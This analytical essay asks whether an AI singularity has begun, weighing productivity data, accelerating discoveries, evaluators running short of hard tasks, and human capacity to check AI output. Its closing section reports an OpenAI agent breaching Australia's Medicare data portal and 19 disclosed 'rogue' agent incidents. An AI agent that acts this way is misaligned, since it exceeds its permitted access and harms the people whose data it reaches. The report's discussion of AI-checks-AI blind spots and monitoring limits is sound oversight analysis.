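| Prices of capital goods | Fall faster and faster | No such acceleration |
| Capital relative to output | Rises | Not rising |
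| Information capital's share of all capital | Rises towards 100% | Rising slowly |
| Wage growth | Speeds up | Slowing |

Four of Nordhaus's six tests for a singularity failed. The other two showed trends toward one, but they were so slow that he concluded a singularity was not near. The forum post *Are we approaching the singularity?* takes this to mean not before 2100. Nordhaus's data predate the AI boom, so his conclusion needs updating.

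### The latest figures

Information capital is the indicator that has changed most. Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who chaired the US president's Council of Economic Advisers, estimates that spending on data centres and their equipment is about 2.5% of US GDP, or $840 billion a year. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* reports a projection that the buildout will average 3.63% of GDP a year from 2025 to 2032, a larger share than went to the railways. But other private investment has fallen from 16.8% of GDP in 2023–24 to 16.1%. The boom has also raised memory chip prices, whereas Nordhaus's model requires capital to get cheaper.

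All this building has had a small effect on output so far. Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, ran the Federal Reserve's main economic model with and without the buildout and found that the buildout had raised US GDP by about 0.3%. Spending above the earlier trend had reached 1.3% of GDP, but he assumes that three-quarters of it went to imports, which do not add to US output. Including the rise in share prices that came with the boom raises the estimated gain to about 0.6%.

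These are one-off gains in the level of GDP, not additions to its yearly growth rate. They also come from spending on AI, and a railway boom can raise GDP in the same way. Even a 6% gain from such spending would be weak evidence of a singularity, which depends on what AI itself produces. That should appear in productivity, or output per hour of work, which Furman left out of the simulation. He believes AI has begun to raise productivity slightly, but calls the signs "debatable and not large".

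*AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (Feng, 2026), an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports figures that Furman gave in July. US productivity had grown by an average of 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, or about 14% in total. AI had perhaps contributed half a percentage point of that total, which would be roughly a thirtieth. Furman expects productivity growth to settle at about 2.5% a year, rather than the 10% some people in Silicon Valley hope for. This optimistic forecast is close to the 2.3% average that ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, gives for 1947 to 2007, and above the 1.6% it gives for the years since.

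Other economists disagree about whether even this small effect exists. *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun* (Ma, 2026) reports that Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford argues AI has begun to raise productivity, citing productivity growth that doubled in 2025. Ilian Mihov of the business school INSEAD told Feng that the gains of 2024 and 2025 did not come from total factor productivity, the part of growth that extra equipment and labour cannot explain. He calculates that this part turned negative in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), by four economists at the Federal Reserve, similarly finds small effects from AI so far and attributes the recent pickup mostly to factors that predate generative AI. One good year is weak evidence against their view, since productivity growth varies widely from year to year.

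One of Nordhaus's indicators has strengthened considerably, but the most important one, productivity growth, is within its normal range. The figures show no sign of a rise toward 30% growth.

### Discoveries

Science might show an acceleration sooner than the economy, because a discovery can appear as soon as someone checks it. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) looked for changes in slope in public records up to early August, with January 2026 as the likely turning point. The results differed sharply by field.

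The discovery of security flaws showed the clearest acceleration. Researchers reported 9 flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, in all of 2025, and 36 in 2026 by late June. For the encryption software OpenSSL, the number rose from 6 to 39 by early August, and AI found at least 18 of the 39. But the number of flaws that attackers exploited grew by only 10% in the first half of 2026, compared with 45% for all reported flaws. Exploitation can lag discovery by months or years, and many of the new cURL flaws were minor, so the number of reported flaws overstates the change in danger.

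In algorithms, METR found no clear acceleration in any of seven long-running series. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained about 50 rating points a year since 2013, none of them credited to AI. In a public contest to train the small language model NanoGPT as fast as possible, AI had made five contributions, which accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. Algorithms are the field closest to AI R&D, so this result is the most relevant of the three to the singularity claim. METR calls the lack of acceleration a puzzle. Companies may be keeping their best algorithms secret, or people may have spent far more on finding security flaws than on improving algorithms.

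Mathematics was in between. By August, AI had helped to solve three problems from five well-known lists, which METR considered weak evidence of acceleration. The evidence became much stronger in October, when OpenAI released results on 372 of about 4,000 open problems it had given a model. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63% of these were full solutions and another 27% settled special cases. Each took about three hours of ordinary computing and cost very roughly $100 to $1,000.

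A company's own list of successes is hard to compare with the past, so *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often mathematical papers mention them and counted how many of the top 100 had been solved. Thirty-two were solved in six months, more than in the whole period from 1992 to 2025. The previous record was four in a full year, so the new pace was 16 times as fast. The ranking does not depend on what AI companies choose to announce, but it favours famous problems over useful ones. The list is also fixed, and at the same pace the remaining 68 problems would run out in about 13 months.

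The mathematics results are by far the best evidence that AI has transformed a field outside AI R&D, but their practical effect is still negligible. The computer scientist Aaronson writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that he knows of no direct applications for any of OpenAI's results, though he expects some once mathematicians have absorbed the ideas. The change had not spread across science by the summer. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (Brand 2026) analysed papers on the preprint server arXiv in June and found no rise in the number of figures, tables or theorems per paper. Output per author had grown, but mostly because papers had more co-authors.

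### Narrow and broad capability

AI might solve famous problems in mathematics and barely affect productivity because its capabilities improve unevenly. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish narrow capabilities, such as optimising code against a benchmark, from the broad capabilities that most valuable work requires. If more efficient algorithms greatly improve the capabilities that help to find better algorithms but only slightly improve the broad ones, AI R&D can advance rapidly while the rest of the economy hardly changes.

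Suppose each 1% gain in efficiency makes AI 2% better at finding further gains, but only 0.2% better at other work. Once efficiency has risen tenfold, AI is 100 times better at finding gains and 1.6 times better at other work.

One likely reason for such a gap is that companies focus their training on tasks that a program can grade, and no program can grade a hospital's reorganisation. But this cannot be the whole explanation, because chess programs and NanoGPT training runs are also easy to score, and neither showed a clear acceleration. AI's abilities may therefore be narrow even within AI R&D. Cunningham and colleagues also allow that AI could become very good at certain optimisations without being able to make every kind of algorithmic improvement, in which case the loop would stall.

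### Does mathematics preview AI research?

Patel thinks AI research is about to change as abruptly as mathematics did. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and in autumn 2026 one solved a Millennium Prize problem in 88 hours. He now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

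He argues that AI research rewards persistence and a wide knowledge of existing ideas, the same qualities that made the mathematics results possible. His example is the Transformer, published in 2017. Researchers already knew that attention, its central mechanism, could pass information across long sequences and let chips do more work in parallel. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented the Transformer two years earlier. If so, a tireless system that tried combinations of known ideas might have found it. But the example relies on hindsight. Although the parts were available, the system would also have had to recognise the winning combination among many that looked just as good in small experiments.

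Toby Ord's doubt that AI can ask powerful questions comes from an essay arguing that proof is only part of mathematics, which also advances when people open up new fields. Patel agrees that inventing topology mattered more than settling any one conjecture, but he thinks AI research depends less on such inventions.

Patel even concedes too much when he says that AI's progress has leaned towards finding counterexamples. Leech and colleagues put counterexamples at 21% of OpenAI's results. Among the 300 most-mentioned problems, djbinder puts them at a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of human results over the past decade. Ord's main point still holds, because a person thought of every question on such a list.

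METR's seven series test the analogy more directly, and as of August they counted against it. But mathematics also looked only modestly faster in August, and two months later it had changed radically. The doubled pace at Anthropic also suggests that some progress on algorithms is not public. Mathematics shows that a field with checkable answers can change very suddenly, but not that AI research has already done so. Updating the same seven series would be an easy way to find out.

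### Delay or evidence against

People who believe the singularity has begun can reply that economic effects always take time. Rinehart (2026), in testimony to the US Senate's banking committee, gives the example of electricity. Factories had been laid out around a large central engine that drove the machines through belts, and electric power brought large gains only after manufacturers redesigned the factories. Economists call this pattern a J-curve, because productivity first dips while firms pay for the change and then rises. Furman sees the same pattern now, and estimates that some firms are losing productivity while they work out how to use AI, most have yet to use it seriously, and perhaps 10% have made large gains.

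AI R&D takes time to affect the economy, which is a good explanation for why doubling its pace in 2026 has not changed that year's GDP figures. Weak growth is therefore almost no evidence against the early stages of an intelligence explosion, especially if the gains so far are narrow.

The lack of a clear effect so far is better evidence against the claim that machines already surpass people in general. Electrification was slow partly because people had to devise, test and learn to manage new factory layouts. An AI that was better than people at all intellectual work could do most of that itself, so only construction, regulation and people's reluctance would slow adoption. The more capable AI is, the shorter the delay should be. Anyone who says that AI has passed human ability in general, as Vinge's and Good's definitions require, therefore cannot also assume a delay as long as electricity's.

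The economists' definition requires growth that has not happened, so by that definition there is no singularity yet, regardless of why the growth hasn't occurred.

### Growth figures that would decide it

The best single figure is the growth of output per hour, averaged over several years. GDP alone isn't enough, because a building boom can raise it. But output per hour also goes up when firms cut staff and produce the same amount as before, so total output has to rise as well.

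| Growth a year, sustained | Output doubles in | What it would support |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5% to 2.5% | 28 to 47 years | Normal growth, with or without help from AI |
| 5% | 14 years | A clear break with the post-war record, but no singularity |
| 10% | 7 years | A transformed economy, still well short of explosive growth |
| 30% | 2.6 years | The economists' singularity |

Averaging matters most for the lower rows. If a single year's growth typically differs from the trend by 1.5 percentage points, a five-year average typically differs by about 0.7. With five years of data, we could not tell 2.5% growth from 2%, but we could easily tell 5% from 2%.

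Explosive growth would probably give some warning. If the growth rate started at 2.5% and doubled every two years, it would reach 5% after two years, 10% after four, and 30% after just over seven. Today's ordinary figures therefore cannot rule out an economic singularity in the 2030s. If AI matched the best experts in every field by 2030, as Patel expects, and productivity were still growing at 2.5% several years later, that would be much harder to explain by delay.

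## The argument that progress outruns human tracking

People could lose track of AI development long before productivity figures change, and some definitions count that loss as the singularity itself. The Week, for example, describes the singularity as the point at which "humankind can no longer keep up" with AI's self-improvement. Spelled out, the argument behind this definition runs as follows:

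1. AI raises the rate at which new results and new AI systems appear.
2. Human attention and understanding grow slowly.
3. Tracking requires human understanding.
4. No tool closes the gap.
5. So beyond some pace, humans lose track of AI development.
6. That loss is the singularity.

The last line is a claim about what "singularity" means, so someone could accept everything before it and still deny that losing track of progress amounts to one.

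### From predicting to keeping up

The argument developed from Vinge's claim that nobody can predict what happens after greater-than-human intelligence arrives. He first noticed the problem among science-fiction writers, who felt "an opaque wall across the future" when they tried to extrapolate technology.

Later versions of the argument are about keeping up with progress as it happens. Thirty years after Vinge's essay, Popular Science's *What happens if AI grows smarter than humans?* quoted the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy as saying that once machines take over science and engineering, "the progress is so quick, you can't keep up". He said this was already happening on a small scale in AI research, where experts no longer knew the state of the art.

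In Vinge's version of the argument, people cannot keep track of progress because the new minds are smarter than they are, so more time would not help much. A pause would let them catch up in Yampolskiy's version, where results arrive too fast for them to follow.

### Four kinds of failure

"Losing track" can mean at least four things.

| Failure | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| To predict | The next model's abilities surprise forecasters | Better forecasting methods |
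| To keep informed | Outsiders learn of a model months after staff begin using it | Disclosure |
| To understand | Engineers know that a change works but not why | Research and time to study |
| To check in time to act | Reviewers find a flaw after people have come to rely on the system | More checking, or later release |

People can track something without being able to predict or explain it. Seismologists can't predict earthquakes, but they record them within minutes. Doctors could see that aspirin relieved pain, though they prescribed it for about seventy years before anyone discovered how it worked.

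In *Unpredictability of AI* (2019), Yampolskiy distinguishes unpredictability from unexplainability and incomprehensibility. His proof that nobody could always predict a superintelligence's decisions uses the same reasoning as Yudkowsky's argument about Deep Blue. He accepts that statistical forecasts could do better than chance. The proof gives no reason to think that people can't read, understand or test what today's AI has already produced.

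### A model of checking

Checking in time is the easiest of the four to model. Suppose people can check everything AI produces today, but output doubles every six months while checking capacity grows by 10% a year. Output then grows fourfold a year, and after t years people can check this share of it:

(1.1 ÷ 4)^t

The share falls to 28% after one year, 8% after two and 2% after three.

The growth rates are invented, but the problem is general. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, defines the load on reviewers as the number of items multiplied by the time each one needs. If the load grows by a higher percentage each year than capacity does, it eventually exceeds capacity, however much spare capacity there was at the start. When capacity starts at s times the load, this takes

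t* = ln s ÷ [ln(1 + g) − ln(1 + h)]

years, where g is the yearly growth rate of the load and h that of capacity. With the invented rates, starting with twice the necessary capacity buys about six months, and starting with ten times buys 21 months. If output doubled once a year instead of twice, the same twofold capacity would last 14 months. Hiring more reviewers therefore buys little time unless their number keeps growing as fast as the load.

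Humans can lose track of AI progress even if it does not accelerate. If the amount they have to track grows by 12% a year and their capacity to track it grows by 10%, people who start with twice the capacity they need will fall behind after about 38 years. The outcome depends on the difference in growth rates and how long it lasts, rather than on progress reaching a particular pace.

### Changing the assumptions

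The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Change | Share checked after two years | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8% | 2% |
| Twice as many checkers from the start | 15% | 4% |
| Only one result in twenty matters, and people know which | 100% of those that matter | 42% of those that matter |
| Machines do 80% of the checking | 82% | 80% |
| The time each result needs halves every year | 30% | 17% |

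If people check only the important results, they can keep up for about 2.3 years before the same decline begins. The decline would never begin if the number of important results stayed constant while the rest multiplied. This is partly realistic, since sixteen variants of one training trick may need only one careful check.

But someone has to find the results that matter. *Epistemic Throughput* (Lei You, 2026) analyses a quick, unreliable screen of K candidates followed by careful checks of only B of them. When the screen is weak, the information it adds to the checks grows with √(J × K × B), where J measures the quality of the screen. If K grows 16-fold in two years and B grows by 21%, this gain rises 4.4-fold. But there are 16 times as many important results to find, so even with screening, the share that people find falls to roughly 28% of its earlier level, compared with 8% if they check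 candidates at random. Screening helps less if the scores follow a bell curve, with few candidates that stand out strongly, because the gain from screening more candidates is then only logarithmic.

Machine checking can solve the problem completely for some work. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, gives the share of output that can be checked as

m + (1 − m) × V ÷ (κ × G)

up to a maximum of 1. Here m is the share of checking that machines can do mechanically, V is human checking capacity, G is the number of items and κ is the human effort per item. In Gan's example, machines do 20% of the checking and people can cover half of the rest, so the share is 60%. If the number of items doubles, it falls to 40%. If machines can do all the checking, it stays at 100% however much output grows.

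A proof checker comes close to that ideal because it can confirm every step of a formal proof that nobody has read. But no such program can establish whether a new AI model would deceive its users, or whether a researcher has interpreted a result correctly.

### Trusting the checker

The only machine that could check work like this is another AI. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) warn in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because the systems share blind spots.

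Suppose an AI makes an error in 10% of its results, and a second AI catches nine in ten errors of every kind. Then 1% of results have an undetected error. But if half of the errors come from a blind spot that both AIs share, the second AI catches none of those and nine in ten of the rest, which leaves undetected errors in 5.5% of results. Adding a third AI with the same blind spot lowers this only to about 5%.

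Naito objects more broadly that people must verify the verifier too, or they are approving work that nobody has reviewed. This is right, but people can verify it without checking every result, by planting known errors and counting how many the AI finds. The work this takes depends on how precise the answer has to be, not on how much the AI produces. The test's main weakness is that people can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Chan and colleagues consider reliable oversight by AI an unsolved problem and add that recent systems have become harder to oversee. The premise that no tool closes the gap is therefore plausible for work without mechanical checks, but it describes the current state of research rather than a permanent limit.

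To keep up in the model by scrutinizing each result less, people would have to cut the time per result by almost three-quarters every year. This seems like the easiest option because better AI should make fewer mistakes. Naito divides the time per result into working out what kind of claim a text makes, judging the claim and responding to it. Greater accuracy mainly reduces the time for judging, partly because reviewers relax when errors are rare. But relaxing makes reviews worse. For example, patent examiners with less time per application search less and grant patents that are less likely to be valid. The number of errors matters as well as the rate. If output grows 16-fold in two years, the error rate has to fall 16-fold just to keep the number of faulty results constant.

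### Nobody ever followed everything

It is hard to dispute that one person's attention grows slowly, but one person's overload is weak evidence of a singularity. For a very long time, no scientist has been able to follow all of science, and the number of scientific articles was growing faster than the number of researchers before generative AI became widespread. Yampolskiy's experts had lost track of the state of the art by about 2023, when AI still did little AI research. If such overload were enough for a singularity, the singularity would have come before the self-improvement that is supposed to cause it.

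Institutions often use samples and summary measures to track things that no individual can follow. No central banker knows every price in a country, but a price index shows inflation well enough to set interest rates. A random sample of 400 results gives the share of faulty ones to within about five percentage points, whether there are ten thousand results or ten million. This kind of tracking requires people to understand the method but not each result.

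Random samples often miss rare dangers. If one result in 100,000 is dangerous, a random sample of 1,000 has about a 1% chance of including a dangerous one. Summary measures have a similar limit, since an index of benchmark scores can track a model's general ability closely and still miss one dangerous skill. So the premise that tracking requires human understanding is wrong for averages and trends, but it is somewhat plausible for unusual cases, where someone has to recognise a problem that no measure was designed to find.

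Institutions can also expand their checking capacity by moving people from producing work to reviewing it. If staff who spent a fifth of their time on checking switched to checking full-time, capacity would rise fivefold. In the model, that gives institutions another 15 months before progress outruns their ability to check it.

There could later be fewer people who can check work well. Gan assumes that people learn to judge work by doing it, so automating junior jobs leaves fewer senior reviewers years later. Gan describes this prediction as untested. Catalini and colleagues expect the same loss, but they also think that practice with AI simulations could help people master a skill faster. The two effects work on different timescales, and no one knows which is larger.

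### Secrecy at any speed

Secrecy can prevent outsiders from tracking AI progress even when it is slow, so their ignorance is weak evidence that progress is too fast for humans to track. Chan and colleagues point out that companies use their new systems internally first, so they could automate much of their research without anyone outside knowing. Existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover this internal use or do not specify which indicators companies must report.

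Secrecy leaves outsiders further behind when AI development speeds up. If they learn about each model six months after staff begin using it, they are six months of progress behind. If the pace of development doubles, the same delay leaves them behind by as much progress as used to take a year. Prompt disclosure would remove most of this gap without slowing development.

### Who has to lose track

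In this argument, "humans" covers the public, governments, outside evaluators and developers, who know very different amounts and can do different things with what they know.

The public's ability to keep track of AI matters because democratic decisions about AI depend on it. *The Singularity will Occur on a Tuesday*, a half-joking essay by Pedersen, fits hyperbolas to five measures related to AI. Only one, the number of papers about "emergent" behaviour in AI, curves towards infinity at a finite date. Pedersen concludes that the singularity is in human attention, and will come when people can no longer make coherent collective decisions about machines. A count of papers on one fashionable topic is very weak evidence for this. The public has also never tracked the design of nuclear reactors or aircraft. It relies on regulators and inspectors to do so, and losing track of AI would be serious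 mainly if they lost track too.

Governments are a better candidate because they can compel companies to act. But if a law takes two years to pass and AI development doubles in speed, AI will have made what used to be four years of progress by the time the law passes. Chan and colleagues expect progress during an intelligence explosion to outpace normal policymaking, and they recommend preparing emergency plans in advance. A government that has already agreed on what would trigger such a plan needs to follow only a few indicators, which is much easier than understanding every new system.

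The government has to be able to trust whoever provides those indicators, which is the case for focusing on outside evaluators. If evaluators lose track of progress, governments and the public have only the companies' word. But evaluators depend on access, so they could again lose track because of secrecy.

Developers provide the clearest test of whether speed alone can stop people from keeping track of AI progress, because they have the records, the models and the people who built them. If they lose track, nobody else is likely to do better. Chan and colleagues warn that as people do less of the research, they could lose both the opportunity and the expertise to find and fix problems.

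Even developers, though, would not inevitably lose track of progress. Naito's model is meant for institutions such as patent offices and courts, which cannot control how much others submit. An AI company decides how many agents it runs and could limit their output to what its staff can check, but competition discourages this. Catalini and colleagues argue that it is rational for a company to deploy unverified AI when it gains the benefits and others bear much of the risk. If they are right, developers would lose track because of their incentives, and rules that changed those incentives could prevent it.

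### Is losing track a singularity?

The argument for defining a singularity by humans' failure to track progress is that people fear a singularity largely because they expect to stop understanding events. The definition captures that fear directly and doesn't require measuring machine intelligence. If the public, governments, evaluators and developers all failed in all four ways, the future would be about as opaque as the one Vinge described. But the definition also covers cases that have nothing to do with a singularity. A company could meet it, at least internally, by firing its reviewers or filling its codebase with worthless text.

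An explainer from the University of Sydney (2026), by contrast, defines the singularity by two features, recursive improvement and intelligence beyond the human level, and treats the loss of prediction and control as their result. Marcus, in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, returns to Good and argues that the crux is something far beyond any human. Vinge's essay supports both. He wrote that without superhuman intelligence "we would get a glut of technical riches, never properly absorbed", which he did not count as the singularity. A flood of machine-made results that people cannot absorb closely fits this description. Because such a flood can have other causes, losing track of progress would not show that a singularity was the cause.

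Losing track of AI progress is best seen as a separate problem from a singularity, though a singularity would make it worse. Toby Ord gives the best reason in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, where he argues that when AI speeds up its own development, capabilities may advance faster relative to safety research, deliberation inside the company developing it, and society's ability to understand and respond. Larger jumps between models would also leave society no chance to learn from the harm done by systems of intermediate ability. These dangers depend on relative speeds, so they could arise well before machines surpass people at everything.

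A singularity might also come without people generally losing track of AI progress. In Altman's version, as Fortune (2026) describes it, the transformation begins while people remain in control. Controlling AI is also different from tracking it. According to The Week, Marcus told his readers that people can still "perfectly well shut this stuff off". That may be true even of systems nobody understands, but being able to shut a system off is of little use if people learn too late that they should have done so.

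How far people fall behind will probably vary by field. Chan and colleagues think AI could speed up attack and defence about equally in largely digital areas such as cybersecurity. In biology, it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people have to manufacture vaccines and give them to one person at a time. For such cases, Ord lists possible restrictions, including a limit on monthly capability gains and enforced pauses at set levels. In the checking model, these would slow the growth of the load, which gives people far more time than a one-off increase in the number of checkers.

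## Evidence on whether humans are keeping track

In 2026, evaluators, scholars, software maintainers and governments each fell behind on some part of what AI was producing. The pace of AI development was the main cause only for evaluators, who have to write new tests about as fast as models learn to pass the old ones.

### Evaluators run short of hard tasks

METR can measure a model's time horizon only with tasks that the model often fails. In January, METR (2026) expanded its test set from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The new set remained hard enough for little more than three months. On 8 May, METR listed Claude Mythos Preview with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours (interval 8.5 to 55 hours). It also added a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable to its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier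 AI Models*.

The top of that interval is 6.5 times the bottom. At the recent pace, with horizons doubling every 3.6 months, that gap is nearly ten months of progress. The interval is so wide because a model that solves most of even the longest tasks has a horizon beyond the range of the data, so a few lucky or unlucky runs change the estimate a lot.

Running the test causes little of the delay. METR runs a model six times on each task, and people then check suspicious runs for cheating. This takes at least one to two weeks, and horizons grow by about 9% in two weeks. Writing harder tasks takes much longer. METR published results from a set with longer tasks on 20 November, more than six months after its warning. At the recent pace, horizons grow about 3.5-fold in that time.

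The delay is hard to avoid because METR measures the length of most tasks by paying skilled people to do them. Suppose it needs 30 new tasks near the limit and three successful attempts at each. That would take 1,440 hours of skilled work if each task takes 16 hours, or 3,600 if each takes 40. If horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow tenfold in a year. The 40-hour tasks would then have to be replaced by 400-hour ones, and the same exercise would take 36,000 hours, or about 18 years of one person's full-time work. METR already estimates the length of some tasks that lack reliable human times, which saves labour but makes the scale less certain.

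### What METR's November update found

The update by Kinniment and colleagues covers only public models. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the update found OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are still doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

METR also added open-ended tasks that depend on judgment, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Models won't saturate these tasks soon, but a score of zero shows only that they can't yet do this part of AI R&D, not how close they are or whether they are improving.

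Epoch AI found a similar gap when it gave six models real tasks from its own work. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met Epoch AI's standard for employees, even though two had the highest scores on the ECI. People can therefore still write tests that the best models fail, but such tests often need human graders, who are slower and more expensive than a program.

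Forecasters have also underestimated the pace of progress. On 14 January, Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest 50% horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of 2026, with a one-in-five chance of more than about 40 hours. Seven weeks later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called the prediction much too conservative because Claude Opus 4.6 had already reached about 12 hours. By November, the best models had reached about a work week, or 40 hours, which was near the top of her range with six weeks left in the year, though METR had changed its tasks in the meantime.

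The trend in time horizons is easier to track than the time horizon of any one model. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for errors in the human completion times. A systematic error as large as the differences between people would change horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The reanalysis did not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks, which could make the doubling time itself wrong.

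Even a correct doubling time doesn't mean that progress is steady. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress will seem to speed up as models cross the easier range.

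Evaluators also disagree about whether progress has recently broken its trend. OpenAI's figures for perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, show a break, while the ECI and another capability index, the MCI, do not. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that the measures differ because models vary in how much they gain from writing more text as they work.

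Evaluators have tracked the direction and rough pace of progress in public models. They have been worse at predicting and explaining progress, and at measuring the most capable models in time.

### More papers than reviewers can discuss

Scholars have fallen behind mainly because of volume. STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, lists 1,665 papers for 2027, up from about 800 submissions in each of the previous two years. Its organisers had expected between 1,200 and 1,600. Submissions have grown even faster in machine learning, the field closest to AI R&D. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* reports that ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences, had 12,000 submissions for 2025, 20,000 for 2026 and 60,000 for 2027.

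STOC's programme committee has 99 members, so each is responsible for about 17 papers. If each paper gets three reviews, that makes about 50 reviews per member in the 13 weeks between the submission deadline and the decisions. Outside reviewers share the work, and both groups may use AI, but the committee still has to discuss and choose the papers.

STOC's organisers worry about understanding as well as volume. AI has made it much easier for people to write papers that solve important open problems without understanding the problem or the field, and they may be unable to answer basic questions about their own results. STOC's new rules therefore move some of the work back to authors. Every listed author must be human and take responsibility for the paper, and no one may be listed on more than five submissions. Submissions are public and carry the authors' names.

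Authors must also record a talk of 20 to 30 minutes that shows their own understanding. Watching all the talks would take roughly 550 to 830 hours, but STOC's *Author Video Instructions* don't require reviewers to watch them. The instructions allow a reviewer to reject a paper for a poor talk without considering its technical merits. This lets reviewers screen papers quickly, but they may reject a correct and important theorem because its authors explain it badly.

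The preprint server arXiv has a similar problem with a much larger flow of papers. Monthly submissions doubled between September 2016 and September 2024, growing about 10% a year. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that they then doubled again in two years, to 40,363, growing about 40% a year. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. At the new growth rate, arXiv has two years to double its capacity instead of eight.

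On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month, as a stopgap. Submissions still rose to 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). October has one more day than September, so the daily rate rose by only about 1%, less than the monthly 3% that 40% annual growth implies. The cap may have had some effect, but one month is too little evidence, especially since submissions vary with the academic year. The cap also can't stop growth from more people submitting one or two papers each.

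Other fields have adopted similar rules. The American Journal of Political Science's *New AJPS Submission Cap Policy* (2026) cites AI's effect on tasks such as assembling a literature review and designing an empirical model.

Avasthi (2026) objects that arXiv's cap makes the amount of science that enters the record depend on how much time volunteer moderators have. She is right that the cap holds back good papers along with bad ones. A limit based on quality would be better, but applying it takes expert attention, which arXiv lacks. Her objection is a stronger argument for better screening tools than for accepting everything now.

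### A proof that people checked without reading

In mathematics, people can check even an enormous result quickly if a machine can do the work. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found the proof with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, Lean's community certified the proof as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

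At ten seconds a line, one person would need about 47,000 hours to read the proof, or more than 23 years of full-time work. Nobody had to read it all, because software could check the steps. Reviewers only needed to confirm that the final statement was the Riemann hypothesis and that the proof added no assumptions of its own.

People therefore established the truth of the result within a day. Understanding it is a different task, and even Levent Alpöge, who guided the work, said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). A version of 76,000 lines followed on 25 November, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with his own computer checks. At the same speed, someone could read that version in about five weeks, but they could follow every line without seeing why the argument works.

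Lean checks whether a theorem is true but not whether anyone understands it, while STOC's videos test understanding but not truth. Which test matters depends on how people will use the result. A mathematician can safely build on a theorem that Lean has certified, even if nobody can explain it. But an engineer who doesn't know why a change raised an AI model's test scores can be much less sure how the model will behave in situations the tests didn't cover.

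### Thousands of reported flaws, few recorded fixes

Software maintainers often know exactly what is wrong but still can't act in time. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the surge to AI and says the share that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%. If that share has held steady, the number of exploited flaws has also roughly doubled.

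Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. VulnCheck counted 217 that the ledger marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). About 4% of the total therefore had a recorded fix. The true share may be higher, because some reports are recent and the ledger may miss some fixes. But even if maintainers had fixed five times as many flaws as the ledger shows, nearly four-fifths would still be open.

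The number of reported flaws is the immediate cause, but how many an organization can handle depends on its staff and tools. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October alone, more than in any earlier full year (Krebs on Security, *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*, 2026). Microsoft has paid staff and can use the same AI tools that find the flaws. Many widely used open-source programs depend on a few volunteers, who have to confirm each report, write a fix and make sure it doesn't break anything else.

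The backlog is only indirect evidence about AI R&D, since most of these flaws are in ordinary software. But it shows that finding problems faster doesn't help much if nobody has time to fix them. An AI company could face the same difficulty if its monitoring tools flagged ten times as many faults in its own code.

### A breach disclosed three months late

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government learned of it in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

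The government went three months without learning of the breach. Reporting a breach takes very little time, so neither the pace of AI development nor the volume of results explains the delay. The dates alone do not show whether OpenAI detected the breach late or knew about it and did not tell the government. The government also did not find the breach itself, which points to weak monitoring on its side as well as late disclosure.

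Incident reports are useful even when companies publish them late. By 16 October OpenAI had disclosed 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026), but most were from May or June, four or five months earlier. A legal duty to report serious incidents within days would help governments much more, provided that companies know the incidents have happened.

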